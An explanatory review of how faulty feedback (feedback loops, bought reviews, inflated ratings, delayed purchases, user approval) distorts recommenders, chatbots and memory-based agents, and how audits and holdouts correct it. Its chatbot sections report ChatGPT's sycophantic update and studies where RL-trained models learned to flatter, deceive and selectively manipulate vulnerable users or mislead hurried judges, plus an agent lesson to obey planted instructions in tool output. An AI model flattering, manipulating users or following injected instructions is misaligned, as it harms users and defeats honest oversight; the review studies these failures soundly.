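Early simulations predicted that recommenders would narrow people's choices by retraining on their own results. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes who each picked one item per round. When the recommender trained only once, the overlap between similar users' choices rose slightly above the ideal level for a while, then returned to it. When the recommender retrained every round, the overlap kept growing beyond what the users' tastes justified, with no extra benefit to them.

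The lack of benefit is partly due to how the simulation was set up. The simulated users already knew, on average, 98% of the value they would get from an item, so even an excellent recommender could add little, while a poor one could still distract them by ranking the wrong items first. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues also found that reweighting the data to account for the recommender's influence could make users both less alike and better off.

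*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a user whose tastes change in response to the items shown. Clicking an item shifts the user's interest in it by a small amount, and ignoring it shifts that interest by the same amount in the opposite direction. When five items were shown at a time, every recommender except a random one soon narrowed the user's interests to the five items whose appeal grew fastest.

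In this model, a recommender that knew the user's interests perfectly narrowed them faster than ones that had to learn from clicks, so the narrowing doesn't come from learning the wrong thing. Jiang and colleagues proved that even random recommendations would eventually push interests to extremes. The prediction therefore depends on whether real tastes change the way the model assumes, which a simulation can't test. Jiang and colleagues suggest constantly adding new items so that no item appears too often.

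Field experiments give more mixed results. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a randomised test of personalised podcast recommendations on Spotify. The recommendations reduced the variety in each listener's podcasts by 11.51%, as the simulations would suggest, but increased variety across all listeners by 5.96%. Listeners became less alike, the opposite of what Chaney and colleagues had predicted. The Netflix result is also evidence against the idea that recommenders inevitably concentrate attention on hits, although individual subscribers could be watching a narrower range while the audience as a whole watches a wider one.

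A newer simulation may explain some of the disagreement. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) found that users who relied more on recommendations could appear to make more varied choices by the end of a run than users who relied on them less. Yet when reliance stayed constant, each user's choices became less varied over time with every recommender and dataset tested. An experiment that compares two recommenders can miss this decline if both cause it. The Spotify and Netflix experiments leave the decline largely untested because they compared different recommendations, not the same recommender after few and many rounds of retraining.

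Offline tests, which use old data, are a poor substitute for live tests because they favour systems that resemble the one that produced the data. *NEXT* (2026) describes a video recommender that suggests follow-ups by reasoning about a video's content. It scores worse on standard offline tests when it suggests sensible videos that users never had the chance to watch. In live tests on a platform with about 100 million users, it raised watch time by 0.53% and the number of different videos people saw by 0.51%.

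Stray and colleagues review a set of large experiments on Facebook and Instagram that bear on the popular worry that narrow feeds, or "filter bubbles", make people more politically hostile. The experiments tried chronological feeds, fewer reshared posts and fewer posts from like-minded sources, and none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization. A 2025 experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues demoted hostile political posts for ten days and found an effect of about 2 points on a 100-point scale of feelings towards the two parties. The five rankings tested by Stray and colleagues reduced the gap in those feelings by 1.5 points on average. The null results count against a large effect of the feed on attitudes, but these experiments couldn't measure what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed and people began to write different posts.

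### Reviews that sellers buy

Clicks may be a poor proxy, but most of them are genuine, whereas sellers can buy reviews. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) found that Amazon sellers recruited reviewers in about 23 Facebook groups on a typical day. Each group had around 16,000 members. A recruit searches Amazon for the product, buys it and posts a five-star review, and the seller then refunds the price through PayPal. The review carries Amazon's "verified purchase" label because the recruit did buy the product.

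Research assistants identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers between October 2019 and June 2020. Once recruiting began, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled, and the average new rating rose from about 4.3 stars to 4.5 before falling back within a month. The products also moved closer to the top of Amazon's search results, with their position numbers falling by about a third.

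The search results are the best evidence here that recruited reviews affected a ranking system as well as ratings. Two months after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, sales and ratings had fallen, but the products had kept most of their gains in search position. Amazon deleted over 40% of these products' reviews, after an average of more than 100 days. The median recruiting campaign lasted six days, so most sellers had finished long before the deletions.

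Fake reviews may not fully explain the better search position, since many sellers cut prices and bought advertising at the same time. He and colleagues could isolate the effect on sales because Amazon suddenly deleted a large number of reviews in March 2020. The sellers of 74 products had begun recruiting reviewers just before or during the purge, so they had tried to buy reviews but got little benefit. Compared with these products, the other products' sales rank improved by about 31%. (The paper reports 45.5%, but its coefficient of −0.375 on a logarithmic scale corresponds to 31%.) The researchers did not make this comparison for search position.

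Sellers of shoddy goods have the strongest incentive to buy fake reviews, so the reviews do more harm than if every product had them equally. By the paper's arithmetic, the seller of a $25 product that costs $20 to make needs about eight extra sales to pay for one fake review. If a worse version costs only $15 to make, the seller needs only 2.4. The false-success rate is therefore likely to be highest for bad products, and that pattern can reverse a ranking. After sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, the share of one-star reviews rose sharply, especially for new products.

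### Ratings that nobody buys but everybody inflates

Honest customers can also distort ratings out of kindness. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) found that on a large online marketplace where employers hire freelancers, the share of jobs with a five-star rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years.

Filippas and colleagues compared the stars with what employers wrote to test whether ratings had risen because freelancers improved. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. From such comparisons, the researchers estimate that more than half of the increase in ratings was inflation. Average ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces for which they had data.

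The marketplace had also begun asking employers for private feedback that freelancers would never see. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. This is the false-success rate if the private answer is the true outcome and four or more stars counts as a success. Employers almost never gave a bad public rating to a freelancer they privately liked.

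After ten months the marketplace started publishing the private scores as averages over several employers. Freelancers still couldn't tell who had given which score, so employers had little reason to fear retaliation. But the private scores immediately began to rise, while the tone of the written comments barely changed. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers didn't want to hurt a freelancer's chances of finding work. This reluctance is hard to fix, because a rating has to affect someone's prospects to be useful to the next employer.

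The study measured ratings but did not test a recommender trained on them. A model trained on many years of ratings would probably score the same quality of work higher in 2015 than in 2008, and would favour freelancers with recent ratings. It would likely also learn little from the latest ratings if nearly all of them were perfect.

### Purchases that arrive after the update

Online advertisers usually care about conversions, meaning purchases or sign-ups that follow a click on an advertisement. A conversion can take days or weeks, but advertising systems update their models daily or hourly because campaigns and customers change fast. Systems that count every click without a purchase as a failure undervalue products that people take time to buy.

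Suppose 10% of clicks on an advertisement for sofas lead to a purchase within a month, but only 40% of those purchases happen on the first day. After one day, 4% of the clicks have led to a purchase. If a purchase is worth $50 to the advertiser, a click is worth $5, but a model trained on labels recorded one day after each click would estimate its value at $2.

Most current methods descend from Chapelle's *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising* (2014), which treats a recent click without a purchase as unfinished instead of negative. The model separately estimates p, the chance that a click ever leads to a purchase, and F, the share of eventual purchases that have arrived by the click's current age. The chance of having seen a purchase by then is pF. For a click that has produced no purchase so far, the chance that one is still to come is

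p(1 − F) / (1 − pF)

For the sofa, this is 0.06 / 0.96, or about 6%. The same reasoning applies to undisputed card payments, some of which will still turn out to be fraudulent.

Day-old labels alone can't separate the share of people who eventually buy (p) from how quickly they buy (F). A first-day purchase rate of 4% could come from a sofa that 10% of people eventually buy or a phone case that 4% of people buy at once. Later methods reweight recent clicks, correct labels when a purchase arrives, or combine labels from several waiting periods.

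*TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) learns F from the purchases that arrive each day, including those from old clicks. Counting the delays of these purchases directly would be misleading, because some days have more clicks than others. For example, a shop might have had 10,000 clicks during a sale a week ago and 1,000 today. If 10% of clicks eventually lead to a purchase, and half of buyers buy at once and half exactly a week later, the shop records 50 purchases from today's clicks and 500 from last week's. It would then seem that 91% of buyers wait a week. TWICE instead divides each group of purchases by the number of buyers its clicks should eventually produce, which is 100 for today and 1,000 for last week, and gets the correct share of 50% for both.

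Those expected numbers come from the model's own earlier predictions, so prediction errors can distort the estimated delays. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method is exact only if the predictions are right on average and buyers' delays stay stable. In a live test on the advertising system of the short-video app Kwai, TWICE raised conversions by 2.061% and revenue by 1.858%, and the company then adopted it for all traffic. Unlike the studies of reviews and ratings, this test measured how better handling of outcome feedback affected a deployed system. The gains are relative to Kwai's existing method, so the loss from ignoring delay altogether could be larger.

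Other recent work changes what counts as the outcome. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) predicts how much money a click will bring in, an amount that may keep changing as the customer places more orders. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) deals with net conversions, which exclude purchases that customers later return for a refund. A sofa that arrives in the wrong colour is first recorded as a sale and then refunded two weeks later, so the model has to wait for data on both the purchase and the refund.

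## What do chatbots and AI agents learn from user approval and success verdicts?

Most chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. AI agents may also receive a verdict from a customer, a reviewer or a checking program on whether a task succeeded. Approval is only a proxy for quality, since people sometimes approve of an answer just because it agrees with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot too agreeable. The update's training had included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

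### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to an earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

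OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The signals' relative weights shape what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

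Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but changes like these can be harmful in combination. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while a newer signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.8. The honest answer has the higher combined score as long as the newer signal has less than 40% of the weight. If three changes each give 15% of the weight to a signal like this, engineers who test them one at a time will see no problem, but together the new signals have 45% of the weight and the model learns to flatter.

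OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't catch the change. The standard tests looked good, and so did a small user trial. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and how much people use the model, so they share the bias of the new training signal. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. It released the update because the trial users liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

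Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this without working out which ratings had led the model to flatter users.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This change should help if people tire of compliments, but it won't help much with someone who leaves a good job on a chatbot's advice and is still grateful for the encouragement a year later. The commitment to block releases is the stronger safeguard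 because it doesn't depend on user approval.

This case comes close to documenting the whole sequence. Users' ratings favoured agreeable answers, OpenAI trained on them, and the resulting model was worse by OpenAI's own account. But neither statement includes results for a model trained with all the other changes but without the ratings, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment.

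### Experiments with vulnerable users and hurried judges

Two experiments from 2024 had already isolated the effect of training on approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on ratings from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

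Spot checks can easily miss this kind of targeting. An inspector who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none that involve a susceptible user. Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using another language model to filter out bad answers. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, making the manipulation subtler.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots on people's preferences. People had three to ten minutes to judge either answers to questions about a long text or programs written to solve a coding problem. After RLHF, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading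 questions and 18.3 for the programs.

By the earlier formula for the reported success rate, if half of the answers are correct both before and after training and people accept all the correct ones, a 24-point rise in the false-success rate raises approval by 12 points. A developer who saw only the approval figures would think the model had improved.

Both experiments have limits. Williams and colleagues deliberately made some of their simulated users susceptible, and Wen and colleagues' judges might have caught more errors with more time. The GPT-4o update is later evidence that approval can push a chatbot with real users in the same direction, but OpenAI described a general change in the model's behaviour, not the selective targeting seen in the simulations.

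### Updating a model from live use

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Cursor's coding model Composer can get a new version every five hours. If OpenAI had updated GPT-4o that often, it would have released about nine more versions during the two days it spent watching its April update, each trained on reactions to a model that already flattered people. Frequent updates also let a developer release a correction sooner, so they are harmful mainly when nobody notices the problem.

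Composer gets more reliable feedback than a general chatbot because code gets tested. A programmer who likes an edit today may delete it tomorrow when the program crashes, so an edit that stays in the codebase is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up. But edits with unnoticed bugs also stay in the codebase, so the 2.28% rise in surviving edits is better evidence that programmers kept more of Composer's code than that the code had fewer bugs.

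Cursor's developers could stop rewarding Composer for invalid commands because a program can recognise them every time, but no program can recognise flattery as reliably.

### Learning from a verdict without retraining

A company that can't retrain a model can still let an agent learn by giving it a memory. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested how much an agent can learn this way from very simple feedback. The agent handled 97 banking requests from a simulated customer and could search about 700 documents of bank policy. A program judged each attempt by checking whether the bank's database ended up in the correct state.

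The agent attempted every request four times. After each attempt, it wrote a short rule in its memory, in the form "when this happens, do that". In one condition, it learned only whether it had succeeded, and after a failure it could record only what to avoid. In another, it also saw the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

| Average success rate | No memory | Verdict only | Verdict and correction |
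|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

For Mistral Large, verdicts alone raised the success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, a gain of only about four percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly one to seven). Corrections raised it to 2.6 times the baseline. Verdicts helped mostly with tasks the agent could already sometimes solve without memory. Of the 84 tasks it never solved without memory, it solved 5 with verdicts and 22 with corrections.

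All three authors work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system in the test. They released their data and code but ran each condition only once. The more important limitation for deployed systems is that every verdict was correct. Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback can be late, missing or wrong, but they did not study this.

On hard tasks, even a modest error rate could make a large share of an agent's apparent successes false, and the share is larger for weaker agents. In the verdict-only condition, Mistral Large solved 5 of the 97 tasks on its first attempt. If the verdicts had wrongly marked 10% of the 92 failures as successes, the agent would have stored about nine false successes alongside five true ones. Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks on its first attempt in the condition with corrections, so the same error rate would have added about seven false successes to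 26 true ones.

The memory's design would also make some wrong lessons hard to remove. Under its instructions, the agent must never contradict, weaken or add exceptions to a rule marked as verified, and must put any conflicting evidence in a separate note. This keeps a careless agent from damaging good rules, but it would also preserve a verified rule that came from a wrong correction.

Lessons can also spread between agents. When Mistral Large used the memory that Sonnet 5 had built, its success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9%, a larger gain than it got from its own corrections. Sonnet 5 also improved with Mistral Large's memory, from 24.8% to 31.4%. The experiment transferred only lessons based on true feedback, but nothing in the method would prevent false ones from spreading too.

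### A user who rewards shortcuts

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested wrong feedback. The benchmark includes 108 questions on subjects such as health, finance and food safety. The agent starts with a mixture of sound and misleading notes in its memory. It then answers three related questions in a row, and the system stores each answer for use in the next round.

In one condition, a language model plays a biased user who gives negative feedback when a safe answer has a drawback and positive feedback when the agent takes a risky shortcut. For example, someone with a headache may be pleased to hear that coffee helps and annoyed by advice to see a doctor. An agent with several such reactions in its memory may start to recommend coffee for every headache.

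The misleading notes did most of the damage. Without any special protection, the models gave unsafe answers to between 77% and 92% of the third-round questions even when there was no user feedback, and the biased user added two to nine percentage points. The effect was clearer when the researchers gave the agents safety instructions and a tool for correcting their memories. These are the shares of unsafe answers from five of the protected models:

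| Model | No feedback, round 1 to round 3 | Biased feedback, round 1 to round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% to 43% | 52% to 61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41% to 34% | 41% to 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20% to 17% | 22% to 27% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 44% to 26% | 45% to 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66% to 76% | 66% to 82% |

In the first round, before any feedback reached the memory, the two conditions were almost the same. Four of the models then became safer without feedback. With the biased user, three of those four became less safe, and the fourth improved much less. The exact size of each difference is uncertain because there were so few questions, but all five differences are in the same direction.

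The simulated user is harsher than most real users, who presumably appreciate caution at least some of the time. It favours the shortcut every time, so the two error rates in the earlier formula add up to more than 1 and the better answer gets the worse report. The safety labels also came from another language model, although they matched human labels about 96% of the time on a small sample.

### True feedback and false lessons

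An agent can also draw a false lesson from accurate feedback. Suppose a support agent apologises to a customer, replaces a lost bank card and receives the verdict "resolved". If the card never arrives, the verdict is false, and better reports would fix that. But even if the card arrives, the agent may wrongly note that apologies resolve lost-card complaints. Better reports would not prevent this mistake, because the verdict was already accurate.

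In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) found a clear example of a false lesson learned without outside feedback. They left 13 agents on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with blocks to stack and hills to climb but no assigned goal. The agents kept notes, and the researchers later gave them tasks such as building the tallest tower they could in an hour.

Agent 7 was among the worst tower builders. Its notes wrongly stated that placing blocks on top of each other was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. After the researchers erased every mention of this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers than an unedited copy, over five runs each. Erasing a true lesson reduced another agent's output from six towers to two on a task that required it to make extra blocks.

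These edits are strong evidence that the notes caused the behaviour, though the researchers chose only a few agents to edit. A belief like agent 7's can also prevent its own correction, because an agent that stops placing blocks gets no new evidence about placing them. But another agent, which had recorded that a rock could not be placed, tried again from a higher position and succeeded.

Agents that have to learn from failure often seem to misinterpret what happened. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents write lessons only after failed attempts, without telling them that they had failed. The tasks included household chores in a text-based simulation, customer service and online shopping. The researchers then read the lessons and compared them with what had happened.

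In 20% to 44% of the updates reviewed, depending on the model and task, the agent treated something that contributed to the failure as a success. One agent concluded that an exhaustive search that had used up its budget was a good way to search. In 25% to 53%, the agent blamed the wrong cause or missed the right one. A single update could contain both errors. Agents also dropped important conditions. For example, one turned a lesson about returning to the previous page before searching again into a rule to leave every page of results that way. The stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, generally made fewer of these errors than Qwen3.5-27B, but it still made many.

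When Zhao and colleagues removed the wrong lessons by keeping only those they had checked by hand, the agents did somewhat better on the tasks they had originally failed. On new tasks, the agents did no better than agents with no lessons in four of the five comparisons, which covered two pairings of model and method on two or three sets of tasks each. Telling the agents the true verdicts produced limited gains on new tasks. Learning from successful attempts produced larger gains, perhaps because a successful attempt contains a whole sequence of steps that works, while a failed one may reveal only one mistake.

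This also qualifies the result from Tablan and colleagues, whose agents handled the same 97 requests four times. On their first attempt at each request, the agents with memory did no better than the agent without it, even though they had already stored lessons from most of the earlier requests. The lessons helped when the same problem came back, which is useful to a bank with many similar customers, but they didn't make the agents better at banking in general.

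### How a deleted lesson can return

Deleting a false lesson may not be enough if it has already influenced other records. Suppose an agent learns to always choose the cheapest product and follows this rule in 20 shopping tasks. Even after somebody deletes the rule, the records of those tasks still show the agent choosing the cheapest product. If the agent draws new lessons from those records, it may relearn the same rule.

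*More Memory, Worse Agents* calls this "error reproduction" and tests a way to limit it. The agent keeps raw records of its attempts and their outcomes. For each new task, it can write fresh advice from the relevant records, which it then discards. The paper compares this design with others on household, shopping and science tasks, using three language models and ten rounds of learning.

Agents that discarded their advice succeeded in 59.9% of new tasks on average, compared with 53.5% for agents that kept only raw records and about 49% for those that stored lessons, with or without the records. In a more direct comparison, the agents used the same method and differed only in whether they stored or discarded the advice. Discarding it was better in all four settings, by 3 to 28 percentage points. In the worst case, Llama-4-Scout with stored advice completed 26.7% of household tasks, about the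 same as an agent with no memory.

These results are good evidence against storing lessons indiscriminately. They are weaker evidence that errors get reproduced, because the paper found an association between earlier and later lessons but didn't prove that one caused the other. Stored outcomes can also be false, but keeping them still has a practical advantage. If the records are corrected, new advice drawn from them will reflect the correction, while a stored rule will stay the same.

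### Testing a lesson before storing it

Another approach is to test each lesson before adding it to the agent's memory. The simplest test is to check whether the agent's score improves with the new lesson, but scores also change by chance. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that revise their own memory software and keep any revision that raises the score. When the researchers reran an unchanged system, it failed on a different set of questions. At least half of the improvements the systems accepted were small enough to be due to chance.

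On one benchmark, a system received 117 failures to learn from, but only 40 came from a fault in how it stored, found or used its memories. About a third of the failed answers became correct when the system tried again, and another third stayed wrong even when the researchers supplied the relevant evidence. A system that revises its memory after every failure will therefore make many changes that can't help.

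Fang and colleagues improved one of the systems by evaluating each revision more than once and accepting it only if it repaired more answers than it broke. Together with more reliable information about which failures recur, this raised accuracy on new questions by about three to five points. However, repeating an evaluation reduces only random errors, so a judge that always accepts flattering answers will still accept them.

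Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, propose a stricter test. The agent writes down each lesson together with the situation in which it applies, the effect it should have and a way to check that effect. The system then tries the lesson temporarily on three kinds of cases:

- eight in which the lesson ought to help
- sixteen chosen to expose it, such as cases that look similar but need a different action
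- sixteen that the agent could already solve

The system stores the lesson only if the average score on the first group rises by at least three points, no more than 5% of the second group fail, and the third group loses at most one point on average. A single failure in the second group blocks the lesson, since one in 16 is about 6%. If the failures follow a clear pattern, the system narrows the lesson once and tests it again.

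One agent learned to edit the existing calendar entry whenever a user said "reschedule". This helped with similar requests but failed in 3 of the 16 difficult cases, such as when the user wanted a second event. The system then limited the lesson to requests to change an event's time when exactly one event matched. The narrower lesson failed in none of the difficult cases and kept about three quarters of the original benefit. Another lesson, to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output, also improved some results. It failed in 5 of the 16 difficult cases, including some where an attacker had planted the instructions, and the system rejected it.

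With the full test, 3.6% of the stored lessons were harmful on other tasks, compared with 10.6% when the test left out the difficult cases. A lesson that fails in one out of ten similar cases would still pass all 16 difficult cases about 19% of the time, so passing them doesn't guarantee that a lesson is harmless.

The method depends heavily on its checker. In the main experiments, a program verified each result, for instance by inspecting a database or testing code. When the researchers replaced these programs with a language model's judgement, the share of harmful lessons rose from 3.6% to 9.4%, almost as high as it was without the difficult cases. The method also excludes any case it can't check reliably. Tang and colleagues leave learned or approximate checkers to future work.

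Most chatbot advice has no such program to check it. If a thumbs-up from the user were the check instead, the lesson "agree with the user" could pass all three parts of the test. It would raise ratings in the cases it was meant to improve, pass the difficult cases because people like agreement there too, and leave the ratings of earlier answers intact. The GPT-4o update passed its trial with users in much the same way.

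## How can wrong feedback be detected and corrected?

Testing a model on the same faulty reports it learned from will not reveal its faults. Finding them requires information that the system's ordinary log lacks, such as an inspector's findings, a later version of the same label, or the result of a decision the system would not normally make. Each source exposes some kinds of error and misses others. Engineers who know the error rate can often correct for it with a short formula, but a small mistake in that rate can undo the correction.

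### Why the log isn't enough

Schmitt (2026) proved in *Algometrics* that past data can fail to show the effect of deploying a model. The main example is finance. Suppose a signal has usually preceded a 1% rise in a share price, and a fund starts buying whenever the signal appears. The fund's orders may move the price, but past prices can't show by how much, because the fund wasn't yet trading on the signal.

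The theorem uses a simple model of the next outcome:

Y = μ(H) + βA + ε

Here H is the history so far, μ(H) is the average outcome if the system does nothing, A is the size of the system's action, β is the effect of one unit of action, and ε is noise. In the old data A is always zero, so β drops out and every value of β fits equally well. Once the system acts, its prediction error depends on β, so no method can work out that error from the old data alone, however much there is.

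The proof assumes that the action affects the next outcome linearly, that the noise averages to zero for every history and action, that variances are finite, that squared error is the measure, and that the deployed model sometimes acts. Real markets are more complicated, but a method that fails under such simple conditions can't work in general.

A deployed system's log includes its actions, but that may not be enough to estimate their effects. If repair software always recommends realignment for one vibration pattern and never for any other, we can't use the log to separate the effect of realignment from the effect of the pattern.

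The hidden effect can even reverse a comparison between models. Suppose one model predicts the full 1% rise, another predicts 0.25%, and the fund buys in proportion to the prediction. The first model is more accurate on past data. But if the fund's trading lowers the actual rise by 0.6 points for each point predicted, the price rises by 0.4% after the first prediction and 0.85% after the second, so both are off by 0.6 points. If the trading has any larger effect, the second model is more accurate.

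The fund can estimate β by setting the size of some orders at random. Ordinary regression can then separate the effect of the orders from the effect of the signal, and Schmitt's bound on the error halves when the number of observations quadruples. This result again assumes a linear effect, along with bounded inputs, well-behaved noise and enough variation in the orders. It isn't based on market data, but it uses the same logic as any randomised experiment.

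All of this concerns a system's influence on true outcomes. Detecting false reports requires an independent measurement. If a technician writes "fixed" after every realignment, randomizing the system's decisions would not expose the false reports, because the technician would also write "fixed" after randomly chosen realignments.

### Auditing a random sample

The most direct check is to sample cases at random and measure their true outcomes another way, as the Butt Report did with photographs from many raids. At the factory, an inspector could visit each sampled drive on day ninety. The check must not fail in the same way as the original outcome report. For example, a second aerial photograph of a decoy could repeat the error in the first.

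The number of true failures needed to estimate a false-success rate f to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is

1.96² · f(1 − f) / d²

For a rate near 60% and a margin of error of five percentage points, the audit needs about 370 true failures. The inspector can't tell in advance which repairs failed, so the sample has to include successes as well. If half of all repairs fail, the audit needs about 740 cases, and if one in ten fails, it needs about 3,700. An audit of 740 cases is about as informative for a log of ten million repairs as for a log of a hundred thousand.

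Options A and B from the earlier example need separate audits because their error rates differ. Estimating A's false-success rate of 10% takes only about 140 failures, which an inspector can find by auditing about 350 cases. The two audits together need nearly 1,100 cases, or about seven months' work for one inspector at an hour per visit.

The inspector can make fewer visits if nobody reports a success as a failure. All reported failures are then real, so the inspector needs to visit only reported successes. About 230 visits would be enough to estimate B's true success rate to within five points. The reduction depends entirely on that assumption, which this design can't test.

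### Saved labels, holdouts and random decisions

Engineers can detect errors due to delay by saving a dated copy of the labels and comparing it with the labels for the same cases months later. *Delay Complexity Dimension* includes such a comparison for about 16 million clicks on advertisements. Labels from the first 12 hours contained about 45% of the information about eventual purchases, and labels from the first 30 days contained 98%. When models were trained to rank the clicks, the one trained on the earliest labels had an AUC only about two points lower than the one trained on the final labels, so early labels can lack much of the information without making a model much worse.

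This check requires little more than storage and time, but it is impossible if the database overwrites old labels. It also misses errors that nobody corrects, such as a "fixed" code on a drive that later failed.

A holdout is a random set of cases in which people don't see or use the system's output. Comparing these cases with the rest shows how the system changes outcomes. Smaller differences require larger holdouts to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 60% to 50%, a study needs about 385 cases with the system's output and 385 without it. To detect a fall from 60% to 58%, it needs about 9,500 of each.

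A holdout can also supply clean data for retraining. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) calculates the best holdout size for updating a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that aspirin makes less likely. A larger holdout makes the score more accurate for everyone else but leaves more women without a score. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size was about 10,300, or 2.6%, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,100 to 12,400. These figures are based on published statistics and synthetic patient data.

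Under a common assumption about how models improve with data, the best holdout size grows only with the square root of the population, so four times as many pregnancies would need a holdout twice as large. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend erring on the large side, because harm can rise faster when the holdout is too small. They also warn against replacing the holdout with patients who had a score but no treatment, since those patients are not a random group. The ethical objections to withholding predictions from patients still apply.

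A holdout doesn't detect false reports. If the factory randomly assigned machines to options A and B and compared the technicians' codes, it would find success rates of about 64% and 80%. It would then choose B, the worse repair, even if the randomisation was flawless. The trial also needs audited outcomes.

Occasional random decisions fill the gaps that selective labels leave. In the example of the bank with 1,000 similar-looking applicants, officers lend only to the 500 who have steady work. If the bank also lends to a random 50 of the other 500, about 25 will repay, so it can estimate the rejected group's repayment rate at 50%, give or take 14 points. It makes about 25 bad loans to get this estimate, compared with about 250 if it had lent to all 500.

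| Method | Deception by an opponent | Misreporting by staff or customers | Delay | The system's own influence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of a random sample | Yes, unless the opponent can fool the audit too | Yes | Yes, if the auditor waits | No | Inspections |
| Early against matured labels | Only if the truth comes out later | Only if someone amends the record | Yes | No | Storage and waiting |
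| Holdout | No | No | No | Yes, for changed outcomes | Worse decisions for some people, if the system works |
| Random decisions | No | No | No | Yes, for missing outcomes | Some knowingly risky decisions |

### Working back from the reported rate

The formula for the reported success rate r also works in reverse. If f is the false-success rate and m is the share of true successes that people report as failures, the true rate is

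p = (r − f) / (1 − f − m)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. Researchers now apply it to language models that grade other models' answers, as in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). It requires reports that are better than chance and error rates that hold for all the cases in question. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also states the first condition.

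The result is sensitive to errors in the false-success rate. Option B has a reported rate of 80% and m is zero, so a false-success rate of 60% gives a true rate of 50%, ten points behind A. If the false-success rate is mistakenly estimated at 50%, the formula gives 60%, and B appears to tie with A. At 40%, B appears to be ahead. The audit of 740 cases is only just precise enough to show that B is behind, since a margin of five points around 60% puts B's true rate between 43% and 56%, compared with 60% for A.

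Lee and colleagues give the uncertainty in general form. With n reports in the log, n₀ audited failures and n₁ audited successes, the squared standard error of p is approximately

[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² · f(1 − f)/n₀ + p² · m(1 − m)/n₁ ] / (1 − f − m)²

A bigger log shrinks only the first term, so past a certain point only more auditing helps. The denominator is the square of the slope from the original formula. If the slope falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the same uncertainty in the inputs produces four times the uncertainty in the answer. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same estimator, and its error analysis assumes that the audited sample is independent of the log.

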